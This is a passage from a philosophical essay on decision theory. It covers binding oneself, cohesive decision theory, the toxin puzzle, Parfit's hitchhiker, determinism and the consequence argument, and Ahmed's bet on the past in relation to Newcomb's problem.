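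Eve needs a much more reliable device than Anna does. Suppose Eve's device leaves a one-in-ten-million chance that she takes any given piece, independently of the others. Over infinitely many offers, she is still practically certain to take infinitely many pieces, so the device is worthless to her. A poor device would still give Anna a proportionate share of the benefit of a good one.

Schwarz reads Arntzenius and colleagues as concluding that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, and he has some sympathy with that view. However, they deny that lacking this ability is a deficiency in rationality. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats Eve's position as closely analogous to having intransitive preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together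 leave them poorer, although nothing in their preferences is obviously defective.

### Meacham and cohesive decision theory

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it. Eve's expulsion would then be no objection to standard decision theory, since she would stay in the garden if she could bind herself.

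The principle has an awkward consequence for causal decision theorists, including Arntzenius and colleagues. One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer, and causal decision theorists often respond with cases in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

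The evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, whether she hears that she will win or lose her bet, because a winning bet on them pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet costs less. She can expect to be $7 down after ten games. The causal decision theorist ignores the announcements, always backs the Yankees and can expect to be $7 up.

If the evidential decision theorist could bind herself before the announcements, she would commit to backing the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle her loss doesn't count against her theory. The causal decision theorist's loss still counts against hers when the predictor acted before she was born, because she had no way to influence that forecast. If we accept the principle, the argument from riches once more favours evidential decision theory.

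Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that adding a binding device creates a different decision problem, with more options, and that doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. He compares this excuse to dismissing a theory's failures because they would not arise for an agent who could toss a coin to decide. He accepts that a theory is not at fault if no theory could do better without binding, but he constructs a theory that can.

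Cohesive decision theory tells an agent to perform the act that it would have bound itself to perform if it had been able to. It evaluates policies, which Meacham calls comprehensive strategies. A policy assigns an act to every situation the agent might meet. For a policy S and possible worlds w, the formula is:

CoEU(S) = the sum, over every w, of ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows S. In an evidential version, this is the probability of w given that the agent follows S. In a causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if the agent followed S. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation.

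A policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, so what the agent has learned still matters, but it does not change the ranking of the policies. Meacham also gives a variant that uses the agent's present utilities and its present estimate of its initial probabilities. The theory is closely related to updateless choice, in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before the present observation.

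Eve has no best policy, since for every finite number of pieces she could take, a larger one is better. But many policies keep her in Eden, and cohesive theory does not require her to take every piece. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential version implies that a person who has no device and has only just heard of the predictor should take one box. The causal version should imply the same only if her following a one-box policy could influence the forecast, which it presumably could not if the predictor made the forecast before she was born.

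One objection to cohesive decision theory is that it seems unreasonable for an agent to act on her initial probabilities when she now knows more. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility given her current beliefs, and that she is reasonable by the standard of his theory. This reply shows only that the theory is consistent, and he thought causal decision theorists had shown no more than that about their own theory when they explained away the one-boxers' wealth. He relies more on his theory's verdicts in particular cases.

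Some of those verdicts are uncomfortable, as he admits. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that if she goes, she will probably start drinking. The best policy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive theory she should go. The sophisticated Ulysses, who predicted his own weakness and went straight home, seems to have reasoned better. Cohesive theory bases its advice on what it would be good to bind oneself to, and that advice can be bad for someone who is not bound and may not follow the rest of the policy.

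### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that rules out every device for binding oneself. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You need not drink the toxin to receive the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

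A million dollars is well worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will affect only your health. You can foresee this, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something while planning not to do it.

Timing matters here as it did for Anna. Before midnight you would pay a lot for something to make you drink, but after midnight you would pay to escape it. In Kavka's story, your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, but your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements and hypnosis. You then hope that all past winners drank, because that might make drinking good evidence of being paid, as in Newcomb's problem. Your nephew investigates and finds no such pattern.

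Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and only a reason to drink it could support the intention. "Intentions are only partly volitional," he writes, and he compares them to beliefs, which nobody can adopt just because having them would be useful.

This explanation may be too strict. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, points out that people do form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone might decide today between two equally good acts so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with her work. But she then also has some reason to do what she intends.

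In a stranger example, the agent lacks even that reason. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) examines what the puzzle shows about intention, and Rudy-Hiller retells Mele's case of a man under a curse who drinks any vial of toxin he comes across. The man controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions persist unless he finds a good reason to drop them. Because he will be ill whatever he intends, he has no reason to drop an intention to drink. He can therefore win the million, even though he has no more reason to drink than anyone else.

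Mele infers that ordinary people fail to form the intention to drink because they believe they will not even try to. Rudy-Hiller thinks they believe this because they foresee that they will have no motive that could explain their drinking intentionally. On both accounts, a person predicts tomorrow afternoon's act as she would predict an event in her environment, and this prediction prevents her from intending the act tonight.

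A less accurate scanner would make the puzzle less stark. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a lie detector and estimates that present methods correctly identify about 70 to 80% of both true and false statements. At 75% accuracy, someone who falsely claims that she intends to drink collects the million a quarter of the time and never gets ill, while someone who really intends to drink collects it three quarters of the time. Forming the intention still adds $500,000 to her expected winnings, but it is no easier to do.

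### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same difficulty arises between two people in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. The man cares only about himself, will never see her again and has no contract to sign, so once he is in town he gains nothing by paying.

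Suppose he values rescue at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. If he is someone who will pay, he can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If he is not, he can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. In the desert he should therefore spend up to $979,010 to bind himself to pay, which is almost exactly Anna's price. In town he would spend up to $1,000 to be free of the obligation.

Unlike Anna, he knows the forecast when he acts. He is in town, so the driver must have expected him to pay. He would learn nothing bad about the ride by refusing, because the ride is over. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, he should therefore not pay, and a driver who foresees this will not give him the ride.

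A reader raised the hitchhiker case against Schwarz, arguing that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, so being trustworthy is an advantage. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing. A hitchhiker who would feel ashamed to cheat the driver already has a reason to pay in town, and ordinary decision theories can take that reason into account. The case is difficult only for someone who has no such reason, and most people have one.

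### Carrying out the plan that was best to adopt

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that even such a person can have reason to pay. McClennen calls this idea resolute choice. An agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out, even at a step it would not choose on its own merits. Rudy-Hiller considers them the most prominent dissenters from the view that ordinary people cannot intend to drink the toxin.

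They argue partly that an agent who can keep a resolution doesn't have to pay for something to bind them. Ulysses ended up with 7 when he paid a colleague to drag him out of the bar after one beer. He would get 8 if he could resolve to leave by himself and then do so. Similarly, Anna would not need to buy a device if she could resolve on Monday to take one box and be sure of keeping to it.

Rudy-Hiller reports Gauthier as arguing that someone who intends to drink the toxin will have a reason to drink it, because drinking is part of the best course open to her. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, since she would get the million without the illness, but Gauthier assumes that this is not feasible.

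That assumption is difficult to defend. Kavka stipulates that you may change your mind after you have been paid, so nothing prevents you from leaving the vial alone in the afternoon. If something did prevent you, you would be bound, and on Schwarz's account you would have no decision left to make. Gauthier could answer that nobody can knowingly adopt the plan of intending to drink and then not drinking, which seems right. But this shows only that you could not have planned at midnight to leave the vial alone, not that you should drink from it the next day.

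Critics of resolute choice therefore say that having made a plan is not itself a reason to carry it out. The plan was good because of the benefits of adopting it, and the agent already has those by the time she must act. Arntzenius and colleagues take this view of Eve's revocable plan, which would require her to turn down another piece of apple. But they think a plan can be useful when the agent has no reason to depart from it. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer makes any difference, so he is indifferent each time and a plan only has to break the tie. If he can form an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this makes him more likely to do so, they think it would be irrational not to form it.

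In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing by arguing that a decision takes time and includes its follow-through, just as a good golf swing continues after the ball has gone. A rational person's intentions and beliefs cohere over time, and this coherence links her choice to the prediction through a common cause. Burgess also treats the problem as one of common causes, but he advises taking both boxes once the predictor has its information. The common cause alone therefore doesn't settle whether to take one box or two. A two-boxer can agree that Anna's choice on Friday reflects the state the predictor read on Tuesday, and still ask what she would lose by also taking the clear box.

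Michael Bratman, whose account of plans Verbeek applied to Ulysses, takes a position in between. Rudy-Hiller reports that Bratman lets an agent form an intention for the sake of having it if the agent expects that carrying it out will be rational. Bratman also asks whether the agent would later regret sticking to the intention. Ulysses will be glad the next morning that he went home, but someone who drank the toxin would spend the next day in pain, knowing that the money was already hers before she drank it.

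## Whether a determined act can still be a choice

If Anna has no device on Friday, nothing keeps her from taking either one box or both. But suppose determinism is true and she is going to take both. Then the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws of nature, entails that she will. Even without a device, it is hard to see how taking one box could still be open to her.

### The consequence argument

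The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our acts are not up to us. The argument, as summarized in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, is that the remote past and the laws of nature would together entail everything we do, and neither of them is up to us. Uzquiano, in *The Consequence Argument*, traces this reasoning to a 1975 paper.

Sider, in *Van Inwagen’s Consequence Argument*, sets out a fuller version. A proposition is unalterable if it is true and nothing that anyone has ever been able to do might have had the consequence that it was false. The argument uses two rules:

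- Any necessary truth is unalterable.
- If p is unalterable, and "if p then q" is unalterable, then q is unalterable.

Let H describe the whole world at some moment in the distant past, let L state all the laws of nature, and let F be the proposition that Anna takes both boxes on Friday. The argument then runs:

1. If determinism is true, "if L, then if H then F" is a necessary truth.
2. By the first rule, it is unalterable.
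3. L is unalterable.
4. By the second rule, "if H then F" is unalterable.
5. H is unalterable.
6. By the second rule again, F is unalterable.

The argument does not depend on a predictor or on boxes, so if it works and determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything. The argument does not show that determinism is true, and someone who is sure that people make choices could use the same steps to reject determinism.

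The word "might" in the definition matters. Suppose Anna could have tossed a coin but left it in her pocket. Nothing she could have done would have guaranteed a particular result. If the definition said "would" instead of "might", then "the coin did not land heads" and "the coin did not land tails" would both be unalterable. The two rules would then imply that she could do nothing about the coin's landing neither way, even though she could have tossed it. With "might", neither statement is unalterable, because a toss might have produced heads and might have produced tails. But the premises about the past and the laws then become stronger claims. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* argues that only one of the premises needs the stronger reading.

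*van Inwagen on Free Will* makes the more modest complaint that one premise is highly controversial, not that the argument is obviously unsound. It holds that the evidence for this premise supports weaker premises just as well, which are consistent with compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if determinism is true.

### Lewis on what would have happened otherwise

David Lewis defended compatibilism in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", relying on an account of what would have happened if a determined agent had acted differently.

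If Anna had taken one box, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. If we keep the laws, the past has to differ all the way back. Lewis instead keeps the past the same until shortly before the act, when a small event breaks the actual laws, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Anna's brain. Everything then follows the actual laws again, and she takes one box. Lewis called this event a miracle, but it breaks only our laws. In the imagined world, the regularity it violates has an exception and so is not a law.

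This account fits causal decision theory. The predictor examined Anna on Tuesday and the small violation comes on Friday, so if she had taken only the opaque box, its contents would have been the same and she would have received $1,000 less.

It also implies that if Anna had taken one box, an actual law would have been false. Van Inwagen's side can then ask whether Lewis credits her with the power to break laws of nature. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010) quotes Lewis's reply, which distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of being able to make a proposition false. Anna can make a proposition false in the weak sense if she can do something such that the proposition would be false if she did it. She can make it false in the strong sense only if her act, or something her act caused, would itself falsify it. A person who could throw a ball faster than light could break a law in the strong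 sense. Anna can break a law only in the weak sense, because the miracle would come before her act and help to cause it.

According to Lewis, the consequence argument fails on either reading. On the weak reading, step 3 is false, since Anna can do something such that, if she did it, L would have been false. On the strong reading, step 3 is true but step 4 does not follow. If she took one box, she would herself falsify "if H then F", because H would still be true and F would be false.

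Pruss identifies a principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is easy to deny in this form, because someone can stay up until noon, and the sun would be up if he did, but he can't make the sun rise. A broken law is a harder case because, unlike the sunrise, it would not have happened without the act. Lewis must say that the agent still need not be able to make it happen, and the order of causes gives him a reason to say so.

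In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require an ability to perform miracles, but argues that his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have such an ability. Lewis thought of laws as the regularities in the best overall summary of what happens, so on his view they do not compel events. Beebee thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which, roughly, Anna is able to take one box provided that she would take it if she chose to. Opponents of compatibilism usually reject such accounts, objecting that, given determinism, she could not have chosen to.

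Lewis therefore shows that an ability to act otherwise need not involve an absurd power over the laws of nature. It is less clear whether he shows that Anna has this ability. On his view, though, her act on Friday is still a choice, whatever the distant past entails.

### Formal and effective precommitment

Determinism can also look like a commitment the agent never made. In a 2018 LessWrong post, Chris_Leong distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. An agent formally precommits by taking a binding step, such as signing an enforceable contract, putting up assets as security or, for a program, rewriting its own code. An agent is effectively precommitted if it must, as a matter of logic, perform a certain act later, whether or not it has taken such a step. If determinism is true, agents are effectively precommitted to everything they will do. If the laws of nature fix only probabilities,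 agents are effectively precommitted to those probabilities.

An agent need not know that it is effectively precommitted. On Friday, Anna finds out what she was going to do by deciding.

A formal commitment may also fail to be effective, since a person can sign a contract and then break it. A perfect predictor therefore ignores the signature and looks only at what the person will do. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is close to such a predictor, since she reads the man's face instead of asking for a contract. Most people cannot judge one another so well, so they want a formal commitment. Leong suspects that we overrate formal commitment in Newcomb's problem because we imagine the predictor as a very shrewd human.

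One objection is that a decision problem treats the agent as free to take any listed option, so if we regard the act as already settled, we should remove the alternatives, which leaves no decision problem. Leong replies that a decision requires only that the agent can work out what would follow from each option, not that several futures are really possible.

The label "effective precommitment" may still mislead. Anna's device removes an option, and the bet in Schelling's example lowered a payoff, but effective precommitment does neither. On Friday both boxes are still within her reach, at the same payoffs as before. The label also applies equally to every act in a deterministic world, so we cannot use it to identify which acts someone has removed from her control.

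### Laws and locks

A lock works regardless of what the agent concludes. While Anna wears the device, she will not touch the clear box even if she has an excellent argument for taking it. The laws of nature, by contrast, normally determine what she does partly through what she believes, what she wants and how she adds up the money. If she had reached a different conclusion, she would have acted differently, even though the past also determined which conclusion she would reach.

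Suppose a machine controls Anna's arm and will make it take both boxes at noon, whatever she is thinking. She can deliberate until then, but her deliberation won't affect what her arm does. Advising her to take one box would be as pointless as telling Ulysses, tied to the mast, not to steer for the rocks, whereas advice to an ordinary determined agent can help cause what she does.

The comparison gets harder if the machine works on her mind. Suppose the predictor first decides whether to give Anna the million and then fits a device that leads her to the matching choice. The device uses her normal thoughts, so she notices nothing odd. It would produce the same result in someone with quite different values, by giving that person different thoughts, so the outcome does not depend on who is doing the reasoning. This gives a reason to think the device deprives her of a choice without concluding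 that the laws of physics deprive her of every choice, though they too are outside causes of her reasoning.

In a milder version, the predictor works out that Anna will take one box if she sees a picture of a fish at the right moment, and shows it to her then. If she had seen the picture by accident, we would probably still call the choice hers, and it isn't obvious why the predictor's role should change that. Perhaps it matters that the predictor would have shown a different person a different picture, chosen to get the same result.

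Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, uses a related case against the view that someone can rationally deliberate while believing that factors beyond her control determine her acts. His deliberator believes that whichever act she performs will be the result of deterministic manipulation, and he sees no relevant difference between her and an ordinary determinist. But determinists deliberate about lunch without apparent irrationality, so if there is no relevant difference, perhaps she can rationally deliberate too. It depends on what she believes about the manipulator. If she thinks he will get his result however she assesses the reasons, she has little cause to weigh them. An ordinary determinist need not believe that her assessment makes no difference to what she does.

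### Whether prediction excludes choice

Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* thought that nobody can choose what a predictor has foreseen. On a more careful version of this view, you are not free with respect to an act if someone can forecast it better than chance however hard you try to stop them.

If a friend predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow and you do, that doesn't show you had no choice, because you weren't trying to prove her wrong. Suppose instead that she bets you $100,000 that she can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and be right more than 75% of the time for a month. If she wins, the sceptic says, you were not freely choosing the side, because you had every reason to vary it unpredictably and couldn't. Predictions from a scanner that reads your brain a second before you move don't count, since by then you have made the decision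 and are only carrying it out.

The sceptic concludes that Newcomb's problem offers no choice. Asking what Anna should do is like asking what an already wired circuit should output. If she is free, perhaps because somebody lied to her about the predictor, she should take both boxes. If she isn't, she can only hope to find that she is a person who takes one. If she is unsure, she should take both, because her apparent choice matters only if she is free.

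One reply compares people with calculators. If many calculators work out 71 + 12, they all show 83 without communicating. Somebody who knows arithmetic can predict the answer, but the sum determines it, and a correct prediction has to match. Similarly, Anna's way of deciding determines both what she does and what a good predictor expects. If she ran as a program in a data centre and weighed the same reasons in the same way, she would still be making up her mind, even though her code would determine the result.

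The sceptic answers that it is meaningless to ask whether the calculator ought to show 83 or 84. We can ask which decision procedure would be good to have, but choosing one is a kind of precommitment, and the problem is about what to do now. On this view, an agent has a live choice only if it could, logically and physically, have gone either way until the moment of decision.

The sceptic has a point about precommitment, since Anna can know the advantages of being a one-boxer without knowing how to become one on Friday. But the calculator doesn't compare options or want anything. A person does both, so the lack of advice for a calculator doesn't mean there is none for a person. The bed example is also weaker than it looks, because losing the bet shows only that you can't be unpredictable at will. It doesn't show that on any given morning you could not have got out on the left.

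Someone who advises taking both boxes when in doubt makes the same mistake as the student who thought studying was wasted effort. The adviser assumes that if Anna's act is predetermined, her thinking makes no difference to it, but her thinking may be how the past produces the act.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Many philosophers hold that a choice is open because of what the agent does not yet know. They disagree about how much she can know while deliberating, and in particular about whether she can say how likely she is to take each option.

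Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd for someone to assign probabilities to "things which are under his control and which he can actualize as he pleases". Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and disagrees. He also sets out an argument by Isaac Levi, who faulted both EDT and CDT for allowing such probabilities. Levi calls an option admissible if the principles of choice do not rule it out, and calls something a serious possibility if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes.

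Levi argues that if Anna assigns probabilities to her options, she must be certain she will choose rationally. As a causal decision theorist, she thinks only taking both boxes is rational, so taking one box is not a serious possibility for her. Levi counts an option as available only if it is a serious possibility. Anna therefore has only one available option, and the advice to take both boxes rules nothing out. Levi concludes that if principles of choice are to guide anybody, a deliberating agent must not assign probabilities to her own options.

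For Levi, a live choice needs at least two options that the agent's full beliefs leave open. An improbable option can still be open. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he distinguishes probability one from absolute certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability one, but there is still a serious possibility that it won't.

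Hájek disputes several steps of Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when the time comes. Even if she is certain of both, she may need to deliberate to find out which option is rational, and until then the others remain possible for her. If Levi is imagining an ideal agent who sees the answer at once, it is her rationality that leaves no room for deliberation. Hájek also rejects Levi's sense of "available", holding that an option can be available even when the agent is sure she will reject it. A diner who is certain that he will order red wine is still able to order white, or even a shot of petrol if the restaurant serves it.

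Another argument concerns betting. We often measure how likely somebody thinks an event is by what she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a diner is offered a ticket for $9 that pays $10 if she orders red wine. She will buy the ticket and order red unless she prefers white by more than a dollar's worth. Her willingness to pay is therefore no evidence of how likely she was to order red before the offer. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, accepts this but thinks it shows only that the usual method fails here. The diner may still have a probability for ordering red, and it may help her make other plans.

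Hájek also offers positive reasons for such probabilities. Someone choosing between job offers from two universities may become more likely to accept one when its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even while she is still deliberating. Without probabilities for their own choices, agents would also lack probabilities for some events that depend on those choices. If a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot say how likely she is to worry without saying how likely he is to go there.

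The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Let x be Anna's probability that she will take one box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever option she takes, her probability p that the opaque box is full must be

p = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x.

An agent who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty is committed to a 50% chance that she will take one box. A causal decision theorist who forbids probabilities for acts therefore cannot assign a precise probability to the box being full either. She can still recommend taking both boxes, because the dominance argument doesn't require that probability, but not every decision problem has a dominant option.

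Huw Price, defending Levi's side, holds that from her own point of view an agent has no evidence about what she will choose, or that her authority over the choice overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that someone with special authority on a question has more reason to hold a view on it. Following James Joyce, he suggests that the evidence from an agent's own decision makes her past record irrelevant. More recently, Price has suggested that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for her own choices, but that they are disengaged and do not guide her decision.

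This last suggestion brings the two sides closer. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree essentially about words, because they mean different things by terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova states the disputed thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent would be irrational to rely on predictions of her own choice, or on the evidence for them. Someone could accept this and still think that the agent may assign probabilities to her own choices. For example, Anna may know that she usually takes both boxes, but that does not by itself give her a reason to do so again.

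Some theories do use an agent's probabilities for her own acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes models by Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by gradually changing these probabilities. She becomes more likely to choose whichever option currently looks better, learns something from this about the state of the world, and evaluates the options again. If the evidential link between her act and the box's contents never weakens, a follower of EDT becomes steadily more likely to take only one box.

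Defenders of EDT have suggested that the link weakens, because as the agent learns her own beliefs and desires, the act gives her less evidence about the opaque box. Let a be her probability that this box is full if she takes only it, and b her probability that it is full if she takes both. One-boxing looks better only while a − b is greater than 0.001, since the clear box holds a thousandth of the million. In Skyrms's model, the gap between a and b closes as she becomes certain of either act. As she approaches certainty that she will take one box, two-boxing starts to look better, so she becomes less certain again and can end up stuck just short of a decision. Huttegger changes one assumption and obtains models in which she reaches two-boxing. In his account, EDT and CDT conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

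### Freedom from one's own evidence

Fernandes asks why several options appear open to a deliberating agent, and leaves aside whether the agent really is free. In her example, Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and nothing she believes while deliberating compels her to decide either way. Fernandes calls this gap between an agent's evidence and her decision epistemic freedom, a term she takes from the philosopher David Velleman.

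On Velleman's account, a decision is a belief about what one will do that causes itself to come true. Tamsin wants, perhaps unconsciously, to know what she is doing, so believing that she will stay up gives her an extra motive to stay up. If she was undecided, this may be enough to make her do it. She knows that whether she comes to believe that she will stay up or that she won't, her belief will be true, so she can form either belief without risk of error. This holds even if she has conclusive evidence about which one she will form. Velleman compares her to a doctor who knows where a nurse will take a patient, but who would also be right if he announced a different destination, because the nurse would follow his instructions.

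Joyce and Jenann Ismael hold instead that the agent's belief about her decision constitutes that decision, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Joyce writes that the agent is never "hemmed in" by her evidence. He counts an option as live if she can make it true that she decides on it, whatever her record suggests, and believes that this decision would cause the act.

Fernandes thinks these accounts misuse the idea of justification. Once Tamsin believes that she will stay up, the belief may be justified, since she knows it will make itself true. But that does not justify her in forming it beforehand, when she has no evidence for it. Fernandes suspects that the accounts implicitly rely on an ability to believe things at will, which is no less mysterious than the freedom they are meant to explain. Kavka's remark about the toxin fits this objection: people cannot adopt a belief just because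 it would be useful.

Drawing on Levi and Tomis Kapitan, Fernandes finds more promise in accounts based on ignorance. Tamsin appears free partly because she does not know what she will decide. Levi forbids agents from assigning probabilities to their own choices, but Fernandes requires only that each option be a serious possibility. Tamsin may therefore think it 80% likely that she will stay up and still have a choice to make. On this account, her act can be determined and still be a choice, as long as she cannot work out in advance what she will do.

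*Decisions are not about changing the world* makes the more radical claim that people are automatons and that what they call choosing is learning which possible world they are in. This describes what Anna learns on Friday. She could learn the same thing from an honest predictor, but when she decides, she also brings about the fact she learns.

The machine that moves Anna's arm separates these views more sharply than determinism does. Suppose she doesn't know about it.

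| View | Determined act that follows from Anna's reasoning | Act that the hidden machine forces |
|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | Not up to her | Not up to her |
| Lewis | Up to her, since she is able to act otherwise | Not up to her |
| Undefeatable prediction excludes choice | Not a choice if a predictor could foresee it despite her efforts | Not a choice |
| Joyce | She is free to decide either way | She is free to decide either way, but the decision has no effect |
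| Levi and Fernandes | Open while her beliefs leave several options possible | Appears just as open |

Anna's options may look open to her because she does not know what she will do, but an adviser needs to know more than that. With the machine attached, she would weigh the boxes just as carefully, and good advice would change her conclusion but not what her hand does.

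## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Under causal decision theory, Anna holds fixed whatever she cannot influence, including the distant past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true and she is going to take both boxes, no possible world has the same past and laws but has her taking one box. She therefore cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed when she considers what would happen if she took one.

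Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, argues that the problem arises because facts that are each outside an agent's control can jointly entail something within her control. Van Inwagen would reject this, since his second rule implies that whatever follows from unalterable facts is also unalterable. But anyone who thinks that a determined agent still has a choice, and that she can change neither the past nor the laws, has to accept Schwarz's claim.

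On Lewis's account, if Anna had acted differently, there would have been a small violation of the actual laws of nature. In most decisions this does no harm, for example when Anna cares only about money and the violation doesn't affect how much she gets. It causes difficulty when someone offers her a bet on the state of the distant past or on the laws themselves.

### A bet on the past

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it. He offers Suzie two bets, and she must take one.

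| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Billy then tells Suzie that P is the proposition that the past and the laws of nature determine that she takes Bet 2. Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to take either bet. She would take Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

In Ahmed's exact version, P concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Some of the states the world could have been in that day lead, under the actual laws, to Suzie lowering her hand now. P is true if the world was in one of those states. Nothing she does today can affect this, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p for P whichever bet she takes:

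- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 better for every value of p. It also dominates, since it is better in each column.

However, Bet 1 is sure to lose. If Suzie takes it, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she pays Billy $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Evidential decision theory therefore values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, and recommends Bet 2.

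Causal decision theory gives a different answer because it gives weight to two outcomes that will not occur, winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2. Suppose Suzie is going to take Bet 1. On Lewis's account, if she had taken Bet 2, the world would have been just the same in 10 million BC, so P would still have been false and she would have lost $10.

Suzie can foresee all this without changing her mind. Since she is certain of determinism, p is her probability that she will take Bet 2. As she becomes sure that she will take Bet 1, p falls to 0, which makes Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth −$10. She still prefers Bet 1, even though she expects to lose a dollar on it. Billy can offer her the same bets the next day and win another dollar.

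Ahmed also describes Suzie's mistake in taking Bet 1 as betting, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will fail within the next five minutes, even though she is certain that they will not. She could win Bet 1 only by raising her hand when the past and the laws determined that she would lower it, and that would break a law.

The problem arises even when neither option dominates the other. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe Simone, who may accept or refuse a bet on a proposition H about the past. If she accepts, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Refusing costs nothing. She is 99% sure of H, but she knows that H and the laws together determine that she will refuse. Causal decision theory values accepting at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. Yet if she accepts, H must be false, so she can only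 lose $10.

### Newcomb's problem without the predictor

Suzie's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, except that the distant past takes the predictor's place. Two-boxers have long accepted that their choice leaves them poorer in Newcomb's problem, so they might also accept the loss to Billy.

Ahmed has two replies. The first is that everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, whereas many thoughtful people take both boxes even against an infallible predictor. Those he asked included causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The second is that many sensible people believe in determinism, and a theory of choice ought to serve them, even if advice for people who believe in infallible predictors is easy to dismiss.

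The second reply seems stronger. A poll of intuitions about an unfamiliar bet is weak evidence, and the result depends on how the bet is worded. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, finds two faults in the wording. If P is the proposition that the past *causes* Suzie to take Bet 2, then P can be true only if she takes Bet 2. She can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is not outside her control, and causal decision theory also recommends Bet 2. And if Billy settles the bet by watching her hand, the payoff depends on what she does now, not on the state of the world in 10 million BC, so causal decision theory again recommends Bet 2.

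A reference to the "actual" laws can mislead in a subtler way. Schwarz imagines a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. This is trivially true, so betting against it looks foolish. But suppose someone about to bet on it asks what would happen if she bet against it. Her bet would then differ from how it actually is, so she would seem to win. She has used "as it actually is" in two senses, once for whichever world turns out to be hers and once for this particular world in all its detail. To avoid this confusion, P should list past states of the world, and Billy should pay according to the list.

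With the bet stated this way, Schwarz inclines towards Bet 1. He regards P as a prediction that Suzie will take Bet 2. Learning of this prediction would be good news, but she cannot affect it. People drawn to Bet 2 may be responding to one of the other versions. Still, whatever the wording, anyone who takes Bet 1 in a deterministic world is certain to lose a dollar to Billy, even when he pays by the list.

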